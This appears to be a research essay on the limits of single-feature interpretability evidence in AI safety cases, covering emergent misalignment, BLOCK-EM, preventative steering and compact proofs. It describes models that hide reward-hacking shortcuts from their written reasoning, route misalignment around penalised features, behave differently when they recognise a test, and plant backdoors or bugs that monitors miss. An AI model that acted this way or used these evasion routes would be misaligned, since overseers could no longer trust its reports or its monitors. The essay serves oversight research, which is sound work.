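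To find the cause, Wang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million latents on GPT-4o's middle layer. They picked the 1,000 latents whose activity rose most with the bad fine-tuning, then steered with each. Ten latents had the strongest control over misalignment. Adding one of their directions made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it made the fine-tuned models behave better. The strongest latent responds to the speech of morally dubious characters, so the researchers named it "toxic persona". Several of the others respond to sarcasm.

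Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns to imitate many characters during its original training on text. Imitating a character who gives terrible advice makes the bad answers in the fine-tuning data more probable, so fine-tuning strengthens that character, including its other habits. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports similar features in four models with public weights. Steering aligned models with one feature at a time produced misalignment rates of up to 62%.

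The toxic persona latent can give early warning of misalignment. Its activity rose when only 5% of the fine-tuning examples were bad, even though behavioural tests still showed no misalignment. But misalignment did not depend on this latent alone. Steering with it increased illegal suggestions but not factual errors, while steering with one of the sarcasm latents did cause factual errors. No single latent reproduced the mix of misbehaviour that Wang and colleagues saw in any of the fine-tuned models.

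### The BLOCK-EM penalty

Ustaomeroglu and Qu worked mainly with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers, and a sparse autoencoder with about 131,000 latents for the output of layer 20. They first fine-tuned the model on 5,900 examples of bad financial advice without any penalty, which made it broadly misaligned. They then compared it with the original model to choose which latents to penalise:

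1. They took the 250 latents whose average activity rose most and the 250 whose activity fell most.
2. They steered with each latent, both in the original model to see whether this induced misalignment and in the misaligned model to see whether the opposite push repaired it. They kept up to 80 latents.
3. They steered with each remaining latent at various strengths, allowed at most 10% incoherent answers, and selected the 20 latents with the best effects.

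Finally, they fine-tuned the original model again, this time with a penalty on those 20 latents. Let zₖ be the activity of latent k in the model during training, and zₖ⁰ its activity in a frozen copy of the original model on the same text. K⁺ contains the latents that rise with misalignment and K⁻ those that fall.

penalty = average of [ Σ over K⁺ of ReLU(zₖ − zₖ⁰)² + Σ over K⁻ of ReLU(zₖ⁰ − zₖ)² ]

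total loss = fine-tuning loss + λ × penalty

The average covers the answer tokens in the training data, and λ sets the penalty's strength. If a latent in K⁺ has activity 0.5 in the original model and 0.8 in the new one, it adds 0.3² = 0.09 to the sum. If its activity falls to 0.3, it adds nothing. The penalty is therefore one-sided, unlike the firm's penalty on (h · r)², which discourages both positive and negative projections onto the flattery direction.

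### Results after one epoch

After one epoch (one pass through the training data), Ustaomeroglu and Qu tested the model on 29 prompts that they had not used to choose the latents. Two other language models graded the answers.

| Penalty strength λ | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| 0 | 40% |
| 1,000 | 21% |
| 100,000 | 2.8% |

At the strongest setting, 12% of the answers were incoherent. The graders counted incoherent answers separately, so a model can score as less misaligned by producing nonsense, but that could explain at most 12 points of the 37-point fall. Ustaomeroglu and Qu got a better result by freezing layers 21 to 32 during training, which reduced misalignment from 38% to 3% with almost no extra incoherence.

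The same 20 latents also worked for other kinds of bad training data, with a penalty of λ = 13,000 reducing misalignment by an average of 93% across six subjects. Incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points, and the models became only about 4% less likely to give the bad advice that the data taught them. Keeping that narrow habit was part of the test because the aim was only to stop it from spreading.

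The choice of latents mattered. Penalising 20 random latents did not reduce misalignment, and penalising the 20 whose activity had changed most reduced it only partly. Misalignment fell as the researchers penalised more of the 20 latents, most sharply at around 13. The three latents added between 10 and 13 had little effect on their own, so the drop came from covering enough latents at once. This suggests that the firm's penalty, which covered a single direction, may be too narrow.

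### The return of misalignment

When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for more epochs, misalignment gradually returned, even under strong penalties. With λ = 3,000, about 32% of answers were misaligned after two epochs. The penalty stayed near zero throughout, so the latents had not become more active on the training data.

A similar check would have reassured the firm, which also found that its penalised direction was no more active after training than before. However, the BLOCK-EM penalty covers only the answers in the financial training data, and the model gave its misaligned answers to other prompts, so a near-zero penalty does not prove that the 20 latents were inactive during those answers.

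A simple calculation shows why a penalty might delay a behaviour without preventing it. Let u and v be the strengths of two features that help a model fit its training data, with v only a tenth as effective as u. If developers penalise u, the loss is

loss = ½ (1 − u − 0.1v)² + λu²

The loss is zero at u = 0 and v = 10 however large λ is. The penalty therefore changes which feature the model ends up using, but the model still learns the task, only more slowly. Without a penalty, the model relies almost entirely on u. With a very large penalty, u stays near zero, and gradient descent in small steps takes about 100 times as long to close 99% of the gap between 0 and 1.

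BLOCK-EM succeeds if v produces only bad financial advice, but if v is also part of a malicious persona, misalignment returns once v is strong enough.

### Three explanations for the return

Ustaomeroglu and Qu considered three explanations, more than one of which could be true:

- The 20 latents changed their meaning, so the penalty no longer restrained the right features.
- The model used other directions at layer 20.
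- The layers after layer 20 learned to produce misalignment without help from the penalised latents.

To test whether the latents had changed their meaning, Ustaomeroglu and Qu checked how well the autoencoder still reconstructed the activations at layer 20, and found that it did about as well as before. This is weak evidence that their meaning stayed the same, because two latents could swap roles without making the reconstruction worse. A better test would be to steer the model against the original 20 latents after misalignment had returned and see whether its behaviour improved, but they did not report doing this. When they later compared the original latents with new ones, they reused the original latents' scores from before the penalised training.

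The evidence about later layers is stronger. When the researchers repeated the long training with layers 21 to 32 frozen, misalignment still returned. The frozen layers kept the original model's weights, so they responded to any given output of layer 20 as before, and that output must have changed. In these runs, training could have changed what activates the latents, but not how the latents affect later computation.

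Freezing shows that misalignment can return without changes in later layers, but those layers might still contribute when they are free to change. The researchers took a model in which all layers had been free to change and misalignment had reached about 32%. At every token it generated, they replaced its activation at layer 20 with the original model's activation for the same text. Misaligned answers fell to zero, none were incoherent, and only 2% were refusals. So the changes in later layers were not enough to cause misalignment without a changed signal from layer 20. Because they replaced the whole activation, the test could not identify which directions carried the signal, or rule out that the original 20 latents did.

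In a related test, Ustaomeroglu and Qu restored only the prompt's activations, one layer at a time. Restoring a layer before layer 20 reduced misalignment more than restoring layer 20 or a later one. They treat this as weak evidence that the earlier layers matter. Restoring an early layer also alters the prompt's activations in every later layer, so part of the larger effect is to be expected.

### Evidence for other directions at layer 20

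Ustaomeroglu and Qu looked for other directions by repeating their latent search on the model in which misalignment had returned. They scored each latent by adding the misalignment it induced in the original model to the misalignment it removed from the misaligned one. The 20 best latents averaged 14 percentage points, compared with 24 for the original set.

This shows that layer 20 still had directions that could control misalignment, but not that the model had started to use them. Part of the score comes from steering the original model, where the directions could already have had an effect. The first search probably also excluded useful latents that ranked just below the top 20. Comparing the new latents with those lower-ranked ones would have shown whether the longer training had made any directions more important.

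Ustaomeroglu and Qu then repeated the long training with 100 penalised latents, drawn from both searches, instead of the original 20. Misalignment stayed consistently lower than with the original set, as expected if the model had rerouted through the newly found latents. But in their one-epoch experiments, larger sets generally reduced misalignment more, and at equal size it made little difference which search the latents came from. A set of 100 latents from the first search alone might therefore have worked just as well.

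Together, the tests provide strong evidence that misalignment returned through a changed signal at layer 20, but weaker evidence of rerouting, which here means that the signal used directions outside the penalised set.

### Whether the penalty caused the new route

The extra training might also have caused misalignment for reasons that had little to do with the penalty. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) found that emergent misalignment appears late in fine-tuning, when the model has nearly finished learning the main task. Only two of the 12 open models they tested became misaligned consistently. If overtraining tends to cause misalignment, more epochs should produce more of it, with or without a penalty.

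*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) raises the possibility that further fine-tuning partly overwrites a model's earlier safety training. If so, the model may behave badly without a malicious persona. Overwriting cannot explain every case, though, because Wang and colleagues produced emergent misalignment in a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training.

Researchers could distinguish these possibilities by training one model for several epochs with the penalty and another without it, then comparing the directions each relies on. If both use the same directions outside the penalised set, the extra training is enough to explain the new route. In either case, the firm's claim that its model has not learned to flatter is false if the model flatters customers while the monitored direction stays inactive.

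### Ablation and steering during training

Developers can also constrain a feature without a penalty term. Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, ablates chosen directions only during training, so the model has to learn its task without them. They found that this reduced emergent misalignment about tenfold in two models. A result at the end of training does not show whether the benefit would survive further training without the ablation. Retraining under ablation can also create new routes, as it did when Coalson and Hong used it to make refusal more robust.

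Preventative steering takes the opposite approach by steering the model during training along v, the direction for the unwanted trait. Because the added vector already supplies the trait, the model should learn less of it. Developers remove the vector after training. Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Shifting the Gradient* by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on answers written by an "evil" persona. After training, the model scored 91.7 out of 100 for evil without steering and 33.3 with steering at layer 20. Stronger steering prevented the trait almost completely, but it also stopped the model from learning to write in capital letters, a harmless habit in the same data.

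Grant and colleagues found that ordinary training on this data pushed the activations further along v, while steering reversed the push. When they removed this part of the training signal, the protection weakened but did not disappear, so steering must also work in some other way.

The trait appeared early in training, then stayed at about the same level for the rest of the three epochs rather than gradually returning as it had under BLOCK-EM. However, the researchers added the vector throughout those epochs. To test whether the protection lasts, they would have to continue training on the same data without the vector.

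In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) found that steering gave weaker protection against two other traits, sycophancy (which includes flattery) and hallucination (inventing facts). They fine-tuned three models on examples of each trait. Without steering, the models then expressed the trait at rates of 89% to 100%. The table shows the rates that remained with the strongest steering, and the share of harmful requests that the models carried out on HarmBench, a safety test.

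| Model and trait | Trait expression with steering | Harmful requests carried out, without and with steering |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, sycophancy | 27.9% | 8.2% → 11.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, sycophancy | 59.8% | 20% → 14% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, sycophancy | 76.4% | 48% → 48% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, hallucination | 94.6% | 61.0% → 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, hallucination | 77.3% | 72.3% → 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, hallucination | 70.0% | 91.2% → 6.3% |

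Steering against hallucination changed refusal far more than it changed hallucination. Tang and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on invented facts had weakened the models' refusals, and that steering mostly counteracted this. Each figure comes from a single run, so the smaller differences may be noise. The larger ones still show that a direction named after one trait can mainly affect something else. A developer who measured only hallucination would have missed the change in refusal.

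Ustaomeroglu and Qu compared BLOCK-EM with preventative steering across their six subjects. At similar levels of performance on the training task, BLOCK-EM reduced misalignment more. That comparison does not show which method lasts longer, and neither does the three-epoch plateau under preventative steering, because it came from a different model and different data.

### A penalty on written reasoning

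*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and not part of any production model. Talk of shortcuts in the reasoning fell by 61%, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start. As with BLOCK-EM, the penalised signal stayed low or fell while the behaviour continued. But steering had shown that the BLOCK-EM latents help to cause misalignment, whereas the words in the reasoning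 may only have described the shortcuts. This run is not evidence of rerouting, because the model could have kept taking shortcuts by the same internal route and stopped writing about them.

### Fine-tuning after an edit

Rerouting could also undermine the company's attempt to stop its model from producing ransomware, because anyone who downloads the model can fine-tune it. The company removed the direction r from the model's weight matrices, but fine-tuning changes those matrices and could teach the model to write along r again or to produce ransomware through another direction.

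*Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) reports a related experiment on five models. The researchers built steering into the weights, then fine-tuned the models in ordinary ways. The edits to the weights persisted, even in runs where the original behaviour returned. This is consistent with rerouting, but the researchers did not test whether the steered direction still controlled the recovered behaviour. Fine-tuning might instead have offset the edit along the same direction.

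A little training may be enough to change such a behaviour. Wang and colleagues removed nearly all the emergent misalignment from a version of GPT-4o with about 120 examples of secure code, and correct health advice worked almost as well. They warn that other kinds of misalignment may be harder to remove, and training in the harmful direction may need more or fewer examples. The firm can repeat its tests for flattery each time it fine-tunes its customer-service model, but it cannot retest copies of the model that other people have changed.

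## What a safety case can claim from a single feature

The bank, the company and the firm all assume that no other pathway produces the behaviour they fear. Redundancy threatens their claims in different ways because the bank needs this assumption to hold for an unaltered model, the company for an edited one, and the firm for one it has trained further.

### The bank's monitor

The bank's claim would be false if the agent, on ordinary tasks, wrote backdoors by a route that did not raise the monitor's reading. Self-repair after ablation does not refute the claim, because the bank runs its agent intact. Ablation can still help the engineers find such a route. If a test copy of the agent keeps writing backdoors with the monitored direction ablated, the engineers can study those backdoors and check whether the intact agent ever writes similar ones without raising the reading.

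Suppose the engineers tested the monitor on one kind of backdoor and it caught 99% of them. In use, 90% of the agent's backdoors take that route, and 10% take another that the monitor cannot see. Its overall detection rate is

0.99 × 0.90 + 0 × 0.10 = 0.891

The monitor catches 89.1% of backdoors and misses 10.9%, about eleven times the 1% the engineers expect. Catching every backdoor on the first route would raise the total only to 90%.

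A month without an alarm is correspondingly weaker evidence that the agent planted no backdoor. If the odds of a backdoor were 1 to 10 beforehand, a month without an alarm lowers them to about 1 to 92. If the monitor really missed only 1%, they would fall to 1 to 1,000.

The engineers might add a second monitor that reads a different direction and also catches 99% of backdoors on the first route. If the two monitors failed independently, both would miss only 0.01% of these. But if both directions depend on the same upstream signal, both monitors fail whenever that signal is missing. For example, if the signal is missing for 0.9% of backdoors on the first route and each monitor misses about another 0.1% through unrelated errors, each monitor misses 1% and the pair still misses 0.9%. Neither monitor detects backdoors on the second route, so the pair catches 89.2% of all backdoors, hardly more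 than one monitor alone.

A weaker check that does not depend on the shared signal would help far more. Human reviewers who catch 80% of backdoors, regardless of the backdoor's route or the monitor's reading, would reduce the share missed from 10.9% to 2.2%. The engineers can test whether two monitors are dependent by counting how often both miss the same test backdoor, or by weakening the suspected upstream signal and checking whether both readings fall.

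The monitor's detection rate also depends on what the agent is doing. In an April 2026 risk update on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes a test model that it had trained to put bugs into code once people had used it over several sessions with the same memory file. Anthropic's alignment audit did not detect the problem. Employees were not using models in a way that would trigger the behaviour, so a model like this would do no harm until, for example, a new tool changed how they worked. Similarly, if the bank gave its agent a new tool and half the backdoors then took the second route, the same monitor would catch only 49.5%.

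*Beyond the Black Box* (2026) makes a suitably modest claim for a monitor of this kind, which uses probes trained on SAE latents to give a warning before an AI agent uses a tool. The paper recommends latents because operators can inspect the ones behind a warning, although probes on the raw residual stream predicted better on held-out data.

### The company's edit

Both redundancy and self-repair threaten the company's claim, because users will run the edited model, including on requests that the company never tested. The company can still make a statistical claim about requests like the 500 it tested. If the edited model wrote working ransomware for a share p of such requests, the probability of no successes in the test would be (1 − p)⁵⁰⁰, which falls below 5% once p exceeds 0.6%. The company can therefore say with 95% confidence that the model complies with at most 0.6% of such requests,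 or six in a thousand, compared with 86% before the edit. This bound does not cover other kinds of request.

The word "cannot" also covers whatever people do with the weights after publication, including fine-tuning, but the company can only support a claim about the version it released. If it kept the weights private, it could at least control which version runs and withdraw it if someone found another route.

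### The firm's penalty

The firm's claim is vulnerable to the kind of rerouting seen in the BLOCK-EM experiment, where misalignment returned even though the penalty stayed near zero. The firm also uses its flattery direction both to train the model and to judge whether the training worked. The penalty rewards a low reading however the model achieves it, so a low reading after training is weak evidence that the model does not flatter.

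Anthropic tries to avoid this problem by keeping some measurements out of training. When it finds a fault in a model, it trains on one set of data, checks progress with a separate evaluation, and reserves its audits and monitors for a final test. It says it does not train against monitors that read activations. It has been less successful in protecting the model's written reasoning. A technical error exposed that reasoning to the reward code in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes.

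The firm could similarly penalise one direction and use others, along with behavioural tests for flattery, only in the final check. Even a good result would apply only to the weights the firm tested, so the claim should expire when training resumes.

### How far the objections go

A defender of the company's edit could reply that self-repair is usually partial. The largest Pythia model, for instance, recovered only about a third of what it lost. The remaining damage matters more for long outputs than for single words. Suppose a ransomware program contains 200 tokens that must all be right, and the edited model has a 98% chance of getting each one right. If the errors are independent, the program works only 1.8% of the time. But a user who can test each program has an 83% chance of getting at least one that works in 100 attempts.

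Most experiments on self-repair and circuits used small models and harmless tasks. Nobody knows how many routes a frontier model has for writing ransomware, so it would be rash to predict that the company's edit will fail, but this uncertainty does not support the company's premise either. The evidence closest to the three cases comes from chat models and is mixed. Several features contributed to misalignment in GPT-4o, while ablating a single direction was enough to disable refusal in 13 models.

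Refusal shows that a behaviour can have a single point of failure. If a dangerous ability also had one, a single edit might remove it. Developers would have to show that the ability in question has a single point of failure, and they should not expect that to remain true after further training, because fail-closed alignment created new routes to refusal within a few rounds.

The best defence of single-feature evidence is that it need not support the whole conclusion. A monitor that catches 89.1% of backdoors is still useful alongside other checks. In its *Risk Report* (February 2026), Anthropic does not think that any one of its internal safeguards provides very strong assurance, but it is reasonably confident that together they would detect a model that attempted many acts of sabotage. How much the safeguards add to each other depends on whether they fail independently. Readers may also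 conclude more from a narrow finding than it supports, and Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial understanding among the risks of using interpretability for safety.

### Feature evidence in published safety documents

Anthropic's system cards, which report the tests it ran on its models, include evidence from internal features. Much of this evidence concerns evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, its test results are weak evidence of how it will behave in use.

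Anthropic's 2025 *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* was the company's first to use mechanistic interpretability tools. Transformer's news article about the card, *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, reports that researchers steered the model to suppress features linked to evaluation awareness. The model then mentioned being tested much less often, and in some cases misbehaved more. Anthropic concluded that the model's internal recognition of being tested had grown more salient during training and influenced some of its behaviour even when the model did not mention it. With the features suppressed, the model was still at least as well aligned as earlier Claude models.

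In February 2026, Anthropic ran most of its important evaluations of Claude Opus 4.6 both with and without such steering. Interpretability researchers also spent several person-weeks investigating the model. Anthropic judged it likely, though not certain, that they would have found misaligned goals that were active in many contexts. It did not think they were likely to find misalignment that was inactive in the contexts they studied. Anthropic was acknowledging the same gap that exists in the bank's claim, where a feature may be inactive on the inputs that researchers examine but matter on others.

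The audit of Opus 4.6 also used a method that does not require researchers to choose a feature beforehand. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. The descriptions indicated that Opus 4.6 sometimes recognised that it was being tested without mentioning it, and the researchers confirmed these findings with other methods.

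Anthropic repeated the steering test on Mythos Preview. Suppressing evaluation awareness modestly increased the model's cooperation with misuse and harmful instructions, but had little effect on deception, power-seeking or self-preservation. This is encouraging if the steering prevented the model from recognising tests. Like a removal claim, the inference assumes that the model had no other route to recognising a test. A new probe for evaluation awareness, fitted to the steered activations, could check for one.

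Anthropic acknowledges having no direct evidence that the steering would reliably expose misalignment that depends on recognising a test, and it did not use steering in its most realistic audits. Its main evidence on this point comes from monitoring employees' real use of the model, where there is no test to recognise.

Anthropic also used features to search Mythos Preview's training for problems. *White-Box Interpretability*, an online summary of part of the system card, describes a sparse autoencoder trained on a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model, with latents for concepts such as strategic manipulation and backdoors. According to *Section 4b*, another page of the summary, an automated system regularly sampled training transcripts and flagged them using latents for deception, reward hacking and other concepts. Such a search can find problems researchers would otherwise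 overlook, but the absence of a flag is weaker evidence that a transcript has no problems, because the autoencoder reads only one layer and Anthropic trained it on one snapshot of a model that was still changing.

By late 2026, Anthropic was also scoring how often evaluation awareness affected a model's behaviour. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the blogger cheema (2026) discusses the results for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of its audit transcripts, a judge found that internal readings connected recognition of a test to a concrete choice, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. The blogger objects that the system card gives little indication of the size or direction of these effects. Readers therefore cannot tell how much to discount the audit's results.

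Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) uses four claims, rather than a single feature, to support its overall conclusion that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" in the models covered. Each claim is weaker than the conclusion, calling such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". The claims concern experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, the training of the models in question, and the alignment assessment. The report lists several limitations of this argument, including that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes.

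### Ranking the evidence against other routes

The table lists several ways developers can test for other routes, ordered from weakest to strongest by how well they cover routes nobody has identified.

| Evidence | What a good result shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Single ablation | No other route took over on the tested inputs | Routes used on other inputs |
| Joint ablation | The behaviour stays absent when known alternatives are also removed | Routes outside the tested set |
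| Repeated search until nothing is found | The search method finds no further route | Routes of a kind the method cannot detect |
| Restoring a whole layer state | Every route on the tested inputs depends on a changed signal at that layer | Which directions carry the signal, and what happens on other inputs |
| Formal bound | Unexplained parts cannot change the result by more than a stated amount | Behaviour outside the formal specification |

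Joint ablation is worth doing even when a single ablation has stopped the behaviour, since a second ablation may bring it back. Developers who repeat a search also need to know how often the method finds a route that exists. Conditional co-ablation's top eight candidates in GPT-2 small, for example, included only half of the documented backups. Developers can measure this rate by planting routes in test models. Suppose a search finds 80% of planted routes, and the developers initially think there is a 50% chance that their model has another route. If the search finds nothing, that chance falls to about 17%. Repeating the same search may add little, because it is likely to miss the same kinds of route again.

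Restoring a layer's state covers every direction at that layer, including ones that no search has found. The firm could repeat the test from the BLOCK-EM experiment by copying its original model's activations at one layer into the fine-tuned model at every token. If the flattery stops, the firm would know where to look for the signal, but also that its model had learned to flatter. This test is informative, unlike a swap between two runs of one model, because the two models have different later layers.

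### Compact proofs

Formal bounds could cover hidden routes without requiring researchers to find them. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, developed a way to turn an explanation of a network into a proof of the form

average score of the model ≥ b

The score can measure anything researchers can specify formally, such as whether an answer is correct. A program calculates b from the model's weights, and a mathematical argument shows that b is never higher than the score. The proof takes roughly as much computing power as running the program.

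Gross and colleagues use pessimal ablation, which assumes that the parts an explanation leaves out take the values that would damage performance most. If the resulting lower bound on performance is still high, performance will stay high whatever the unexplained parts do, even if they include a dormant backup that no experiment has activated.

Gross and colleagues demonstrated the method on 151 tiny transformers with one attention head and no MLP layers. Each received four numbers from 0 to 63 and had to output the largest. On average, the models were right for 99.92% of the 16.8 million possible inputs. The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the number just below it, then copies what it attends to.

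The researchers used different amounts of this explanation to construct proofs of different lengths.

| Proof | Approximate operations | Average accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 141 trillion | 99.9% |
| Treat attention, copying and the direct path separately | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use how attention grows with the size of a number | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of adding up errors | 2 million | 34.9% |

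The second proof works because the head outputs a weighted average. If the model is right on certain simple inputs that contain at most three different numbers, it must also be right on combinations of those inputs, so the program has far fewer cases to check. The shorter proofs avoid checking even these cases individually, but they need more pessimistic assumptions.

Assuming the worst about many small errors can produce a bound far larger than the likely error. Suppose an explanation leaves out 1,000 components, each of which can change a logit by at most 0.01. If their effects have random signs, the total is typically about 0.3, but in the worst case it is 10, enough to overturn most answers. Gross and colleagues had a similar problem even in their tiny models. They could approximate the matrix that determines attention very accurately as a whole. But when they approximated its factors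 separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst way, the error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, and the proof guaranteed almost nothing.

One proposal is to replace worst-case guarantees with estimates for typical cases. This would make larger models more manageable, but might give up the protection against hidden routes. An estimate that treats a backup as random noise could badly underestimate its effect if training has shaped the backup to perform a task.

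A guarantee of 95.3% average accuracy still allows nearly 800,000 wrong answers among the 16.8 million inputs, and a dangerous behaviour could occur only on such inputs. Checking every input isn't feasible for a language model, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ different prompts of 100 tokens. The company would also need a formal definition of working ransomware, which is much harder to write than a definition of the largest number.

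Compact proofs may be useful sooner for grading explanations than for certifying models. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) points out that they can be used to assess a mechanistic explanation produced by any method. A more faithful explanation should allow a tighter bound, so a loose bound may be a sign to developers that their explanation leaves out something important.

### A proposal for worst-case guarantees

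In *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) propose using methods from physics to bound the effect of whatever an explanation omits. Physicists use renormalisation to describe a system at a coarse scale while tracking how much the discarded details can matter. For example, they can describe a magnet by the average direction of blocks of atoms without following every atom.

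To apply the method to a network, one would choose a behaviour to measure and an acceptable error, ε, then divide the network's features into a set that matters for the behaviour and a remainder that supposedly does not. The guarantee would be that no change confined to the remainder can alter the measured behaviour by more than ε. For the bank, this could mean that features outside a monitored set cannot raise the probability of a backdoor by more than one in a million.

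Greenspan and colleagues present this as a research agenda and have not yet produced such a guarantee for a language model. They argue that current interpretability tools provide no guarantees about what they miss. They expect rigorous results to come first in toy models and under restricted conditions. They also think a probabilistic bound is more achievable than a strict bound on every omitted component.

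Redundancy makes it hard to decide which features belong in the remainder. Some of the schemes that Greenspan and colleagues discuss rank features by how much they vary, but a dormant backup hardly varies until something activates it. Such a ranking could discard the feature that produces the behaviour when the main route fails. A useful bound would have to cover that case too.

### Rewriting the bank's claim

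The bank's engineers originally concluded that the agent "has planted no backdoors". With the monitor from the example above, and invented figures for the other tests, they could support this version:

> In October 2026, the monitor at layer 24 of agent version 3.2 raised no alarm during routine maintenance of the payment software. In September, it detected 891 of 1,000 test backdoors in the same software and missed the rest, including all 100 that took a known second route. The engineers ablated the monitored direction, alone and together with the components behind the second route. They then searched for further routes until two rounds in a row found none. The same search had found seven of ten routes planted in test models. The tests did not cover other software or tools added since September. This claim expires on 31 January 2027, or earlier if anyone changes the agent's weights, instructions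 or tools.

A manager who read the original claim might have cancelled human code review. The revised claim gives the manager a reason to keep it, because the monitor would miss about one backdoor in nine.
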